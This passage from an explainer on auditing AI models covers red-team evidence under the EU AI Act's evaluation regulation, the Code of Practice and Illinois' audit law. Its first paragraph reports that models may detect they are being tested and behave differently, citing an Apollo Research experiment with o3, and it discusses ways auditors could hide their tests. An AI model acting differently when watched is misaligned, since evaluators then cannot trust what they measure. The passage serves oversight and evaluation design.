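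Adaptive red-teaming may make a model more likely to detect that it is being tested, since long series of strange prompts look like a test. Apollo Research's experiment with o3 shows that this can change a model's behavior by a large amount. An auditor could hide its prompts among ordinary conversations, or use internal access to look for signs that the model has detected the test. Auditors should say whether they checked for this, especially if they report a clean result.

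### Do the new laws accept this kind of evidence?

The EU has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models since August 2026. The Act lets the European Commission evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

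The regulation doesn't mention secure computation, zero-knowledge proofs or enclaves, but it doesn't exclude them. The Commission decides which technical means of access the provider must offer. These may include the weights, the source code, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs, which would be enough for level 4. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, which would probably rule out homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation for large models. A provider that offered only an enclave with very strict output limits might break the rule against constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

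To protect its tests, the Commission can order a provider to turn off any logging that could record the Commission's access. The regulation doesn't specify how the Commission would check that the provider had done so. An attested enclave could provide some evidence, if the Commission trusted the hardware and the people who ran it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code of Practice as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. The code recommends enclaves, or "hardware-based, and attested trusted execution environments", where appropriate, but only to protect unreleased weights. To protect evaluators' prompts, it relies on a promise by companies that sign it not to store or analyse the inputs or outputs of external tests without the evaluators' permission. The same enclave could help companies show that they were keeping this promise.

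Under the code, companies should also use qualified independent evaluators unless they can't find any or the model is similar to one already judged safe. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, far more than some outside auditors have had. It calls for reproducible results. Nobody can exactly repeat a person's adaptive search, but a second team could rerun the prompts from a complete log. One suggested way to show reproducibility is to release test data and code securely to the EU's AI Office, which could then act as the second auditor.

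Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. It is the only one of the three states with AI safety laws to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Skadden. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an auditor every year and can't make the auditor's pay depend on the results. The auditor must check whether the company complied with the law and followed its own safety framework, but doesn't have to test the model. A company could use a signed red-team log as evidence that it had carried out the tests it promised in its framework.

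The Act doesn't mention cryptography, enclaves or attestation either. It instead protects companies' secrets by letting them restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on company premises. Companies must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, but they can redact trade secrets and security details. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version.

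Companies do have to keep that version for as long as they deploy the model and for five more years. A salted hash of the full report, published with the redacted one, would reveal none of its contents. A court that later obtained the full report could use the hash to check that the company hadn't changed it.
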